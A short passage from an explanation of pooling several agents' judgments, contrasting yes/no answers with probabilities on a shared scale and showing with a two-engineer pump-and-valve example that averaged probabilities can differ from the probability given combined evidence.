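| Yes/no answers | each agent's answer on the proposition | answers on related propositions, including the agents' reasons | a strong dictator |
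| Probabilities | each agent's probability for the proposition | probabilities for other propositions | a weighted average |

The condition for probabilities excludes as much information about other propositions as the condition for yes/no answers. But a probability carries more information than a yes/no answer because it shows how strongly the agent believes the proposition, on a scale that all agents share. Numerical penalties on a shared scale avoid a dictator for the same reason.

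Merged probabilities can still be inaccurate when they share a scale. In the earlier example of two engineers whose independent tests both point to the valve, each engineer assigns a probability of 4/7, or about 57%, to pump failure. Every weighted average of their probabilities is also 57%, but the probability given their combined evidence is 4/13, or about 31%.
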